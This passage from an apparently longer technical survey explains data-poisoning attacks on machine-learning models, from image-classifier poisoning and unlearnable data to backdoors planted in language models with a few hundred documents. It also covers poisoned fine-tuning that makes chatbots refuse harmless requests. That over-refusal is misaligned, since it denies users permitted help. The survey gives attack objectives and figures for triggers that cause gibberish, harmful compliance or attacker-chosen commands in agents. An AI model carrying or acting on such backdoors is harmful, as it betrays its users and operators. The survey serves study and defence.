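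Changing one prediction takes far less poison than degrading the whole model. Xu and colleagues applied the same theory to targeted attacks on ResNet-18 and calculated average minimum poisoning rates of 0.04% to 0.34%, depending on the classes involved. They also ran attacks on photographs of dogs, altering 0.1% of the training images, or 50 pictures. The attacks succeeded 66% of the time on the photographs that were hardest for clean models to classify, and 26% of the time on the easiest.

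### Why the losses have been small

One explanation is that a large network may have enough parameters to fit the poisoned examples as exceptions, without changing its answers elsewhere. The label-flipping results match this explanation well. Flipping labels at a rate of 2.9% lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by 1.52 points but barely affected the convolutional network. When Lu and colleagues added as many wrongly labelled images as there were clean ones, the two MNIST networks lost 0.1 points or less.

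Capacity gives less protection against carefully designed poison. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 attack lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 4.29 points and that of the much larger ResNet-18 by 5.54 points. If spare capacity were the main defence, the larger network should have lost less accuracy.

The amount of computation needed to solve the two-level problem seems to matter more. Because of it, researchers tested attacks on small samples, such as 1,000 training images, where poison works better. The 2022 paper repeated two older attacks on the digits 1 and 7 with larger and larger training sets, keeping the ratio of poisoned to clean examples fixed, and both attacks became less effective. This supports the earlier caution about Biggio and colleagues' single poisoned image among 100 clean ones. Some attackers also reduced the computation by simplifying the problem, maximising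 the loss on all the training data, including the poison. One such attack raised the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 0.42 points.

Many attacks were also weak. At the same 2.9% rate, Gradient Canceling did 2.5 to 8.6 times as much damage as the 2022 attack. Gradient matching, a 2021 method first designed for targeted attacks, did more damage than the 2022 attack on all five models, but Gradient Canceling did 2.2 to 6.9 times as much as gradient matching. Even with pixels confined to the normal range, Gradient Canceling did two to five times as much damage on MNIST as the 2022 attack. Nobody has shown that Gradient Canceling is the best possible attack, so the table is a poor guide to the maximum damage that 2.9% of poison could do.

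These results may still overstate the danger from an outsider, who would know much less. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs assume a fixed architecture and access to the clean training data. The 2022 experiments give some idea of how much a wrong guess about the architecture weakens an attack. On MNIST, poison designed against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. But poison designed against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, slightly more than poison designed for logistic regression did, and lowered the three-layer network's by 1.47. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture may therefore do well to design poison against a flexible substitute model, though all these losses are small and the test covered only three models on one easy dataset.

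### Networks with a pre-trained feature extractor

Many developers use a network that someone else has pre-trained rather than train a whole one from scratch. They freeze it and use it as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and train only a final linear classifier on those numbers. In a 2024 paper, Lu, Kamath, Yu and Matthew Yang studied indiscriminate attacks on such systems.

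The threshold theory extends to this case if each image is replaced by its extracted features. The developer is then training a linear classifier, so the system's vulnerability should depend on the separation, spread and room for poison among those features, as in the previous section. Real images can also produce only some combinations of features, which makes a given target harder for an attacker to reach.

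On the other hand, the final classifier often trains on a small dataset, so an attacker can reach a given poisoning rate by changing fewer images. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the classifier had 2,500 training images, so a 1% rate meant changing 25.

### Altering all the data

If the attacker alters every training example, no clean data remain for the poison to outweigh, so the term $g(D)$ disappears from the equation for Gradient Canceling. Very small changes can then make a dataset useless for training. Researchers call such data unlearnable.

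Hanxun Huang and colleagues proposed one method in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). Surprisingly, it makes the training images easier for the network. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the method solves

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\|\sigma_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\sigma_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the change to image $x_i$ and $\epsilon$ keeps it too small to notice. In practice, this means training a network while also adjusting the images so that its loss falls even further. The changes come to carry strong clues to the labels.

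If every dog photograph in the training set contains one faint pattern and every cat photograph another, a network can classify the whole set correctly by detecting the patterns. Its loss is then close to zero, which leaves training little to correct, so the network may never learn what dogs and cats look like. It fails on new photographs because they contain neither pattern. Researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut, as in the title of Yu and colleagues' 2022 paper *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. It is much like the rule "white square means class 0" in the backdoor experiments, except that every training image has a trigger and ordinary inputs have none.

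Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). They started with a network already trained on clean data, held its parameters fixed, and changed each image slightly to raise the network's loss on it. This produced adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a trained model misclassifies them. The developer then trains a new network on these images with their original labels. This probably does harm because a dog photograph altered so that the first network classifies it as a cat teaches the second to link cat-like details with the label "dog".

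Lu and colleagues tested Huang's method on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, mixing altered and clean images in different proportions:

| Share of training examples altered | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on clean test images | 94.95% | 94.38% | 93.10% | 91.90% | 86.85% | 19.93% |

Accuracy falls to about 20% when every image is altered, compared with 10% for random guessing. It stays at nearly 87% when a fifth of the images are left clean, because those images lack the patterns and the network has to learn real features to classify them. The method hardly works for poisoning a small part of someone else's data. Altering 2.9% of the images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by just 0.19 points.

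### Why data owners use it

Few outsiders could alter an entire training set, but the owner of a dataset can do so before publishing it. Most research on unlearnable data therefore treats it as protection against people who train models without permission. Zhu and colleagues describe a company that wants to share dashcam footage with non-profit researchers but not with unlicensed developers. The company publishes an altered version. A laboratory that signs the licence receives a secret key and a program that removes the alterations, while anyone else who trains on the footage gets a poor model.

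This protection only works if the trainer has few other sources. Someone who mixes the company's footage with clean footage from elsewhere could still train a good model. But the table doesn't show that the protection has failed in that case, because the owner wants the altered images to contribute nothing. The right comparison is with a model trained on the clean images alone. If that model also scored about 87%, the altered 80% of the images would have been useless to the trainer.

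Developers can also try to remove the shortcut. In adversarial training, they repeatedly alter each training image, within a small limit, in whatever way most increases the network's loss, and then train on the result. These alterations can cancel or replace a faint pattern, which makes it unreliable. In 2021, Fu and colleagues responded with a version of the poisoning designed to withstand adversarial training, and Lu and colleagues report that the unlearnable data it produced did so.

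Simpler processing, such as compressing or blurring an image, might also work because it discards fine detail, where an invisible change is likely to be. An owner could choose patterns that survive the processing. But the owner is at a disadvantage, because published images can't be changed later, while a trainer can keep a copy and wait for a better way to clean it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in 2022 that this kind of protection provides "a false sense of security".

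Altered data can also disrupt someone the owner never meant to harm. Zhu and colleagues warn that an authorised user might unknowingly train on a protected dataset. They propose adding a watermark, a hidden signal that a user with the key can detect by multiplying each pixel value by a number in the key and adding up the results. A high total indicates that the image has been altered. A developer without the key could not use the watermark to check for alterations.

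### Attacking the order of the data

An attacker may be able to disrupt training by reordering the examples, without adding or altering any. A network learns in small steps, each based on one example or a small batch, so the order can affect what it learns, even though the average loss that training tries to minimise is the same in any order. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2021. In some cases, a single maliciously ordered pass through the data undid earlier training.

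Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to disable parts of a network by choosing the order of its training data. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which are neurons that pass on a positive signal unchanged and output zero for a negative one. When a ReLU outputs zero, the training example sends no correction back through it. A ReLU that outputs zero for every example, called a dead neuron, stops learning and may never recover.

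The ordering attack picks the first examples the network sees. At each position, it tries the unused candidates from a pool of 5,000 and keeps the one that leaves the weights in a chosen layer with the lowest sum, since lower weights should make the signals more negative. The test used a simple network trained on MNIST for five passes through the data. Putting 100 chosen images first, out of 60,000, reduced accuracy from 95.93% to 95.04%. Accuracy fell by 0.54 points with 20 images and by 0.26 points with 50. Since each figure comes from a single run, differences this small could be chance.

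Li and colleagues also created poisoned images. They put a copy of the network into a harmful state, either by choosing the order of its training data or by rearranging its weights. They then calculated how real images of one digit would update the network in that state, and generated synthetic images that would update it in the same direction. They added 200 of these images, all labelled as that digit, to the training set of a separate network and shuffled the data. The poisoned images made up 0.33% of the training examples.

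Accuracy after five passes was about 86% to 88% for most digits, compared with about 96% without poison. That is a large loss for so few images, but the cause is uncertain because Li and colleagues report overall accuracy and not how many neurons died. The attack may have damaged one class and left the rest of the network working, since a classifier that stopped recognising one of the ten digits would also lose about ten points. In one test, with poison labelled 6, accuracy jumped from about 87% to about 94% in a single pass, as it might if the network had suddenly learned a missing digit.

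Adding more poisoned images didn't make the attack more effective, either. With 200 for every digit, 2,000 in all, accuracy recovered almost completely within the five training passes. The effects of some single-digit attacks also faded, and longer training might undo more of the damage.

All three attacks assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model and its data, either an insider or someone who has compromised a training service. A person with that access could do more harm by changing labels or corrupting the model file. But reordering leaves every example genuine and correctly labelled, so an inspection of the dataset would find nothing wrong. A developer could defeat reordering by reshuffling the data just before training, but that wouldn't stop the poisoned images, which did their damage in shuffled data.

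## Can poisoned data make a language model or image generator unusable?

A few hundred poisoned documents can teach a language model to produce gibberish, but only when its input contains a trigger. No published experiment seems to have made a large language model useless on ordinary inputs with so little poison. Researchers have had more success corrupting a single topic, such as vaccines in a language model or dogs in an image generator.

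### 250 documents and a trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation, and also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount of text. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

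Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger, a short made-up tag, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model trained to predict the next token in such documents learns to produce random text after the tag. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and did each run three times, for a total of 72 models.

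They measured gibberish by perplexity. For a passage of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, this is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

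These results are for 250 poisoned documents. The perplexity figures are approximate and come from late in training, as shown in a chart published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
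| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model saw about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked at least as well on it. With 500 poisoned documents, all four models ended with a rise of about 355 to 460. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

The 250 documents created a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model fail only on requests that contain the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still wrote coherent text, and their perplexity stayed low throughout training. Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger on certain websites to make models unusable when they retrieve pages from them. Only people whose questions led the model to such a page would get gibberish.

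### The count in other experiments

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, a public model, from a checkpoint halfway through its original training, and added text that switched from English to German after a three-word trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often.

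The researchers also took three checkpoints of Pythia, the last of which had seen four times as much clean data as the first, and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. All three learned the backdoor within about four batches. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took roughly 4,000 poisoned examples, many more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is spread through training.

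In fine-tuning, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. That is a safety failure and not an outage, but the size of the dataset again mattered little. The curve they fitted to the results is

$$\text{success rate}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoning rate falls from 1.7% to 0.02% of examples, but the attacker's work hardly changes. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

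Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, switch to German more than 80% of the time, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had a larger effect than dataset size. In the smallest dataset, raising the rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

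### Why a fixed number can be enough

The likeliest explanation is that poison attached to a made-up trigger has no competition. Suppose $m$ poisoned documents follow some string with gibberish, while a share $p$ of the $n$ clean documents follow it with normal text. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would write gibberish after that string with probability

$$\frac{m}{m+pn}.$$

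If the string never occurs in clean text, $p$ is zero and the probability is 1, however large $n$ is. But if the string is a word found in 0.1% of 100 million clean documents, 250 poisoned documents give a probability of only 0.25%, and the attacker would need 100,000 to reach 50%. SpamBayes was easier to poison on rare words for much the same reason. The estimate for common words is an inference from how language models learn, since Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could attach gibberish to a common word.

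The formula must be incomplete, because it implies that a single document would be enough, yet 100 were too few. A model learns by many small adjustments, and Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of consecutive steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. This would explain why putting more poisoned data in each batch made the attack less efficient. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution from their larger training sets.

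Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. But another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 written for other users without the German instruction, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

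They explain this with a simple regression. Let $w_{\text{task}}$ be the weight the model gives to the number task and $w_{\text{trigger}}$ the weight it gives to the name. Every poisoned example contains both, so the data determine only their sum:

$$w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{trigger}}\approx 1 .$$

The model can satisfy this by attributing the hidden German trait mostly to the task, and the name then has little effect elsewhere. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the trait, so they imply $w_{\text{task}}\approx 0$. That leaves $w_{\text{trigger}}\approx 1$, so the name now switches the trait on.

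Adding clean training data can also make poisoned images more effective. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on 500 poisoned digits, all with a white corner patch and the label 7, and on correctly labelled digits from other classes. The network classified 9.8% of patched test digits from those other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from the poisoned classes, without the patch, raised this to 60.5%.

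Clean data strengthened the backdoor most when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated instructions weakened this effect, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. However, similar contrasts between clean and poisoned text may have helped the attacks in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Their poisoned documents began with genuine text, and in fine-tuning they paired each poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal.

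### Why broad damage is harder

An attacker who wants a model to fail on ordinary text has to outweigh the clean data that teaches the model to handle it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They corrupted a chosen share $\epsilon$ of the pre-training tokens, trained a matching clean model, and compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed a power law:

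$$\Delta(\epsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\epsilon^{a}.$$

The damage here depends on the share of poison in the training data rather than the number of poisoned examples. In the simplest theory, the exponent $a$ equals 2. Poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$, but the clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small move raises the loss only in proportion to the square of its size. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues found exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to directions in which the loss curves so gently that a little poison can move the parameters a long way.

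If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250 while the training set grows from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share falls 22-fold. The damage also falls 22-fold if $a=1$, and about 470-fold if $a=2$. This assumes that $C$ stays the same, but Halder and colleagues found that it rose with model size, which would offset some of the dilution. They also used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies and warn that the law may not hold at very low rates, so the calculation is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

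*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the tokens in a 100-billion-token training set, about 240 times as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. They wanted to leave ordinary performance intact, so poison designed to lower it might do more harm. The attacks on image classifiers described earlier became several times stronger once researchers optimised them for broad damage. Nobody appears to have tried anything comparable in the pre-training of a large language model.

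### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues measured gibberish in models that had only been pre-trained. Developers normally go on to fine-tune a model and train it on human preferences, usually with more carefully chosen data, and this further training might erase the backdoor.

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pre-training data of models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then put each model through clean fine-tuning and preference training. When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, three of their four attacks had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. One of these, a gibberish backdoor like the one above, persisted even at 0.001%. The fourth attack, which tried to unlock harmful answers, mostly did not persist.

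In Zhang and colleagues' training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million poisoned tokens, more than twice the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that a 250-document backdoor would remain in a finished chatbot. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, which gave their largest models a smaller amount of clean data than developers would normally use.

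Souly and colleagues used the language-switching backdoor in their own tests of persistence. Further training on clean web text weakened it slowly. Fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced its success rate in Pythia almost to zero, and 100 such examples brought the rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. But these examples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who didn't know what an attacker had planted couldn't choose them as well.

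Hu and colleagues studied a more complicated backdoor, in which the trigger makes a model that carries out computer tasks run a command chosen by the attacker. They used models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and followed pre-training with clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked on the finished models, even though one success in 32 attempts at a prompt would have counted. However, each result comes from a single training run.

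Larger amounts of poison gave erratic results. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the attack worked on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The larger models also had larger training sets, so the poisoned share of the data fell as model size rose, but the success rate followed neither that share nor the number of poisoned documents. Chance may account for much of the variation, since three runs of the largest model with the same trigger and 0.1% of tokens poisoned gave success rates between 3.8% and 20%.

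The wording of the poison had a more consistent effect. Some documents imitated conversations in which the trigger led to the command, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose. In the 4-billion-parameter model, with file paths containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger and 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the prose version worked on 92.7% of prompts and the imitated conversations on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites habits of response more easily than beliefs about the world. If so, a gibberish backdoor might be hard to make durable, because it is purely a habit, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it can persist with enough poison.

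These experiments support the near-constant count well for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have publicly repeated the experiment on a larger model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that producing gibberish in models of this size doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a much larger commercial model, and Anthropic says the same. Hu and colleagues' experiment gives this objection some support, because its attacks with 250 documents never succeeded.

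*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to poison 100,000 to 1 million web pages to get 250 documents through collection and filtering and into a model's training set.

### When an ordinary word is the trigger

A backdoor can do more damage if its trigger is a name or phrase that customers already use.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, made a model unreliable on one subject by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to the data that taught it to follow instructions. In one case, the poisoned model did poorly at classifying, summarising, editing or translating any text that mentioned Joe Biden. The fault spread to hundreds of kinds of task that weren't in the training data. A news organisation using such a model would find it unreliable on one politician but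 normal on others.

The experiment with the name Michael shows that the affected group can be as small as the people who share a first name. A model that answers in German is unusable for a Michael who can't read German. Clarke and colleagues taught a single model five such backdoors at once, each linking a different name to a different language.

Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger could be used to target a single organisation. The backdoor worked about as well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents (92.0% of prompts) as on paths that had (92.2%), so the model had learned the general pattern. An attacker could in principle poison a model's training data so that it produces gibberish whenever such a pattern appears, disrupting one company's work without sending any requests. Hu and colleagues did not test this, and their successful attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents.

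### Teaching a chatbot to refuse

A chatbot that refuses harmless requests is useless to the people making those requests, even if its refusals are polite and fluent. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that poisoned fine-tuning data can cause this without a trigger. They had another language model respond to ordinary instructions with plausible reasons for not helping, then paired those refusals with the original instructions as training examples. Poisoning at most 10% of the examples was enough to make the fine-tuned models start refusing ordinary requests in the same way.

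An attacker can poison training data with refusals to harmless instructions. This affects the whole service, because the model may then refuse any request. The poisoned examples are also hard to spot. Each is a grammatical answer that a cautious assistant might give, and developers deliberately include refusals to dangerous requests. To catch a poisoned example, a reviewer would have to notice that the instruction was harmless.

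Fine-tuning can also make a model too cautious by accident. Souly and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The original model refused 6% of them. It refused 29% after fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, and 39% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model more compliant when a trigger was present, but the dataset also contained an equal number of refusals to harmful requests, which may have taught the model to refuse more widely.

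That comparison covers 100 questions and one model of each kind, so the gap between 29% and 39% could be chance. The rise from 6% to 29% is too large to be chance, but it came from fine-tuning on unpoisoned data. The same fine-tuning also cut accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering in the expected multiple-choice format. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore cause a sudden rise in refusals or errors, and an operator would need to rule it out before suspecting poison.

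### False medical knowledge

Poisoned pre-training data can also worsen a model's performance on a single subject without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced part of The Pile, a large public collection of training text, with medical misinformation written by a language model (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025).

In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to generate. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model produced 4.8% more harmful content than an unpoisoned one. Clinicians judged the output without knowing which model had written it.

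Only other text about vaccines counteracts the poison, and such text is a small part of a general training set, so $p$ in the formula above is low. The attack therefore needs more poison than one that uses a made-up trigger, but far less than one that lowers the model's quality in general. It affects everyone who asks about vaccines. In another experiment with more poison, the models also produced more harmful content about medical subjects the attackers hadn't targeted.

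An increase of 4.8% would not make a chatbot unusable. Most of its answers would be as good as before, and a 4-billion-parameter model makes many medical mistakes anyway. But users of a medical information service can't tell which answers to distrust, and an operator that discovered the problem might well have to withdraw the service.

The operator might not discover the poisoning through testing. The poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical language models, such as sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Choosing the right answer from a list is a different task from writing a safe paragraph, and few questions in a general medical exam concern any one poisoned topic. As with subpopulation poisoning, an average over many subjects can hide a failure in one. Alber and colleagues had more success when they compared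 the claims in the model's output with a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of harmful passages.

### Nightshade and image generators

An image generator may be trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but only a small fraction show any particular thing. An attacker who wants to corrupt what the model learns about dogs therefore has to compete only with the other pictures of dogs. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2024) exploits this with a tool that artists can apply to their work before publishing it, so that models trained on it without permission are harmed.

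Suppose the artist wants a generator to draw cats when users ask for dogs. Nightshade takes a photograph of a dog, $x_{\text{dog}}$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the photograph resemble a cat to a feature extractor $F$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\lVert F(x_{\text{dog}}+\delta)-F(x_{\text{cat}})\big\rVert .$$

A limit on $\delta$ keeps the change hard for people to see, so a person who checks the picture will agree with its caption, "dog". A generator that trains on the picture, however, learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. The poison is more potent when every picture is altered to resemble nearly the same cat image, because the poisoned pictures then all push the model in one direction.

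Fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt the output of SDXL, a widely used image generator, for a chosen prompt. The test continued training an existing model, so it doesn't show that 100 images would have the same effect on a model trained from scratch on many more clean pictures of the prompt's subject, such as dogs.

The damage spread to related concepts. A model poisoned on "dog" also made mistakes on "puppy" and "wolf", because the generator represents words with similar meanings by similar numbers. Replacing the poisoned word in a prompt with a synonym therefore did not reliably avoid the problem. Poisoning one concept left unrelated subjects largely intact. But when Shan and colleagues poisoned a few hundred concepts in the same model, its images deteriorated in general and it could no longer produce meaningful ones, which made the whole service unusable.

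This route to broad failure differs from the one Halder and colleagues measured. The attacker has to outweigh only the clean data for each concept, rather than all the clean data at once, and some of the damage comes from effects spreading between related concepts. The attack still takes many poisoned images in total, because every concept needs its own supply. It is unclear whether the same approach would work on a language model. Alber and colleagues saw some spread between medical subjects, but nothing like a general collapse.

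Nightshade works only if developers train on the altered images as they find them. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a countermeasure called *LightShed*. Anyone can run Nightshade, so they applied it to their own images and trained a network on the pairs of original and altered versions. The network learned to reconstruct the alteration. If it detects one in a new image, the developer can discard the image, or subtract the alteration and train on the result. LightShed detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy.

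At that accuracy, filtering would leave very little poison. If a developer collected 100,000 poisoned images of dogs and the filter missed 0.02% of them, 20 would get through, fewer than the number that corrupted SDXL. This calculation assumes the errors are spread evenly and the artists use the version of Nightshade the filter was trained on. A new version could produce alterations that LightShed doesn't detect, at least until somebody trains it on them. As with unlearnable data, the new version would protect only images the artists had not yet published.

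## Can poisoned data make a service slow or expensive to run?

Poisoned data can make a language model slow and expensive to run, but in the experiments published so far this happens only on certain requests. One poisoned fine-tuning example has made a model write about thirty times as much text as usual when someone asked it to repeat something, while its other answers stayed as good as before. Another attack, sponge poisoning, makes a model use more computation on every input, but the attacker has to interfere with the training process and not just the data.

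### Why a correct answer can cost too much

A language model reads a prompt in one pass, then makes another full pass through its parameters for each token it writes. It also stores information about all the earlier tokens, so it uses more memory as the text grows. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that cost and delay therefore rise roughly in proportion to the length of the output. A 16,000-token answer takes about 32 times as much computation as a 500-token one, even if both end with the same correct sentence. Other customers may also have to wait, because they share the same processors.

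An image classifier produces a single label, so its answer can't get longer, but the energy it uses can vary. Many neurons output zero for a given image, and some chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, which don't affect the result. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that 44% of a network's operations involve zeros on average, and that a chip designed to skip them halved energy use.

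### Sponge poisoning

Cinà and colleagues trained classifiers to produce as few zeros as possible while still giving the right labels. If $D$ is the training set and $P$ the part of it that the attacker controls, the attacker wants

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)-\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in P}E(x,\theta),\qquad E(x,\theta)=\sum_j\frac{\phi_j^2}{\phi_j^2+\sigma}.$$

The first sum keeps the classifier accurate. $E$ approximately counts the neurons with a non-zero output, where $\phi_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ and $\sigma$ is a small positive number. With $\sigma=0.0001$, an output of zero counts as 0 and an output of 0.1 counts as 0.99. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to energy use relative to accuracy.

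The researchers measured the effect in a simulator of zero-skipping chips. These results are for an attacker who controls 5% of the training examples. Energy is shown as a percentage of what the network would use without zero-skipping. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign images, and CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Energy, clean | Energy, poisoned | Increase in energy |
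|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 90.6% | 74.9% | 91.5% | 1.22 times |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.0% | 87.6% | 68.9% | 88.9% | 1.29 times |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 76.7% | 95.5% | 1.25 times |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 93.3% | 90.9% | 70.8% | 94.8% | 1.34 times |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 76.2% | 78.7% | 67.3% | 97.5% | 1.45 times |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 77.1% | 79.6% | 62.7% | 97.8% | 1.56 times |

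Controlling 15% of the examples made little difference. The attack can at most cancel the energy a chip saves by skipping zeros, so it has nothing to cancel on a chip that doesn't skip them. A network that normally uses 62.7% of the full energy can't be pushed beyond 1/0.627, or about 1.6 times its usual consumption. That could drain a phone's battery or make a real-time system miss its deadlines, but an operator with spare capacity could keep a web service running.

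In sponge poisoning, the attacker leaves the images and labels alone and changes the parameter updates computed from them. This requires control over the training, for instance because a company has outsourced it or because the attacker takes part in federated learning. Sponge poisoning is therefore model poisoning in the narrow sense, and Cinà and colleagues leave a data-only version to future research. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) doesn't provide one either, because it applies the same training algorithm to small networks for mobile devices.

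The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sponge poisoning as a backdoor that makes a language model's output longer. The experiments above did not involve a trigger or generated text, so they are not evidence for this effect.

Cinà and colleagues repaired some poisoned networks by training them further with the sign of $\lambda$ reversed. This cut the energy use of a poisoned VGG-16 on CelebA from 98.4% to 55.5% and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. But a good repair took about as much computation as training a new model.

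### Answers that don't stop

A language model ends its answer by producing a special end marker. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how long models would write if simply asked, by sending 125 requests for very long outputs to seven models. The average output stayed below 2,000 tokens because most models refused or stopped early. The researchers suspected that the longest answers in a model's fine-tuning data limit how much it will write, so one much longer example could raise the limit.

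Researchers tested a poisoning attack on two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack cost less than a dollar and used ten training examples, the minimum that OpenAI accepted. Nine were ordinary, and one had a repetitive answer that ran to the models' output limit of 16,384 tokens.

On 100 requests to repeat something, GPT-4o then wrote 16,384 tokens on average, compared with 489 after fine-tuning on ten clean examples. GPT-4o mini's average went from 584 to 16,384. On ordinary prompts, quality scores changed by at most 0.1 on a ten-point scale, and answers were about as long as before.

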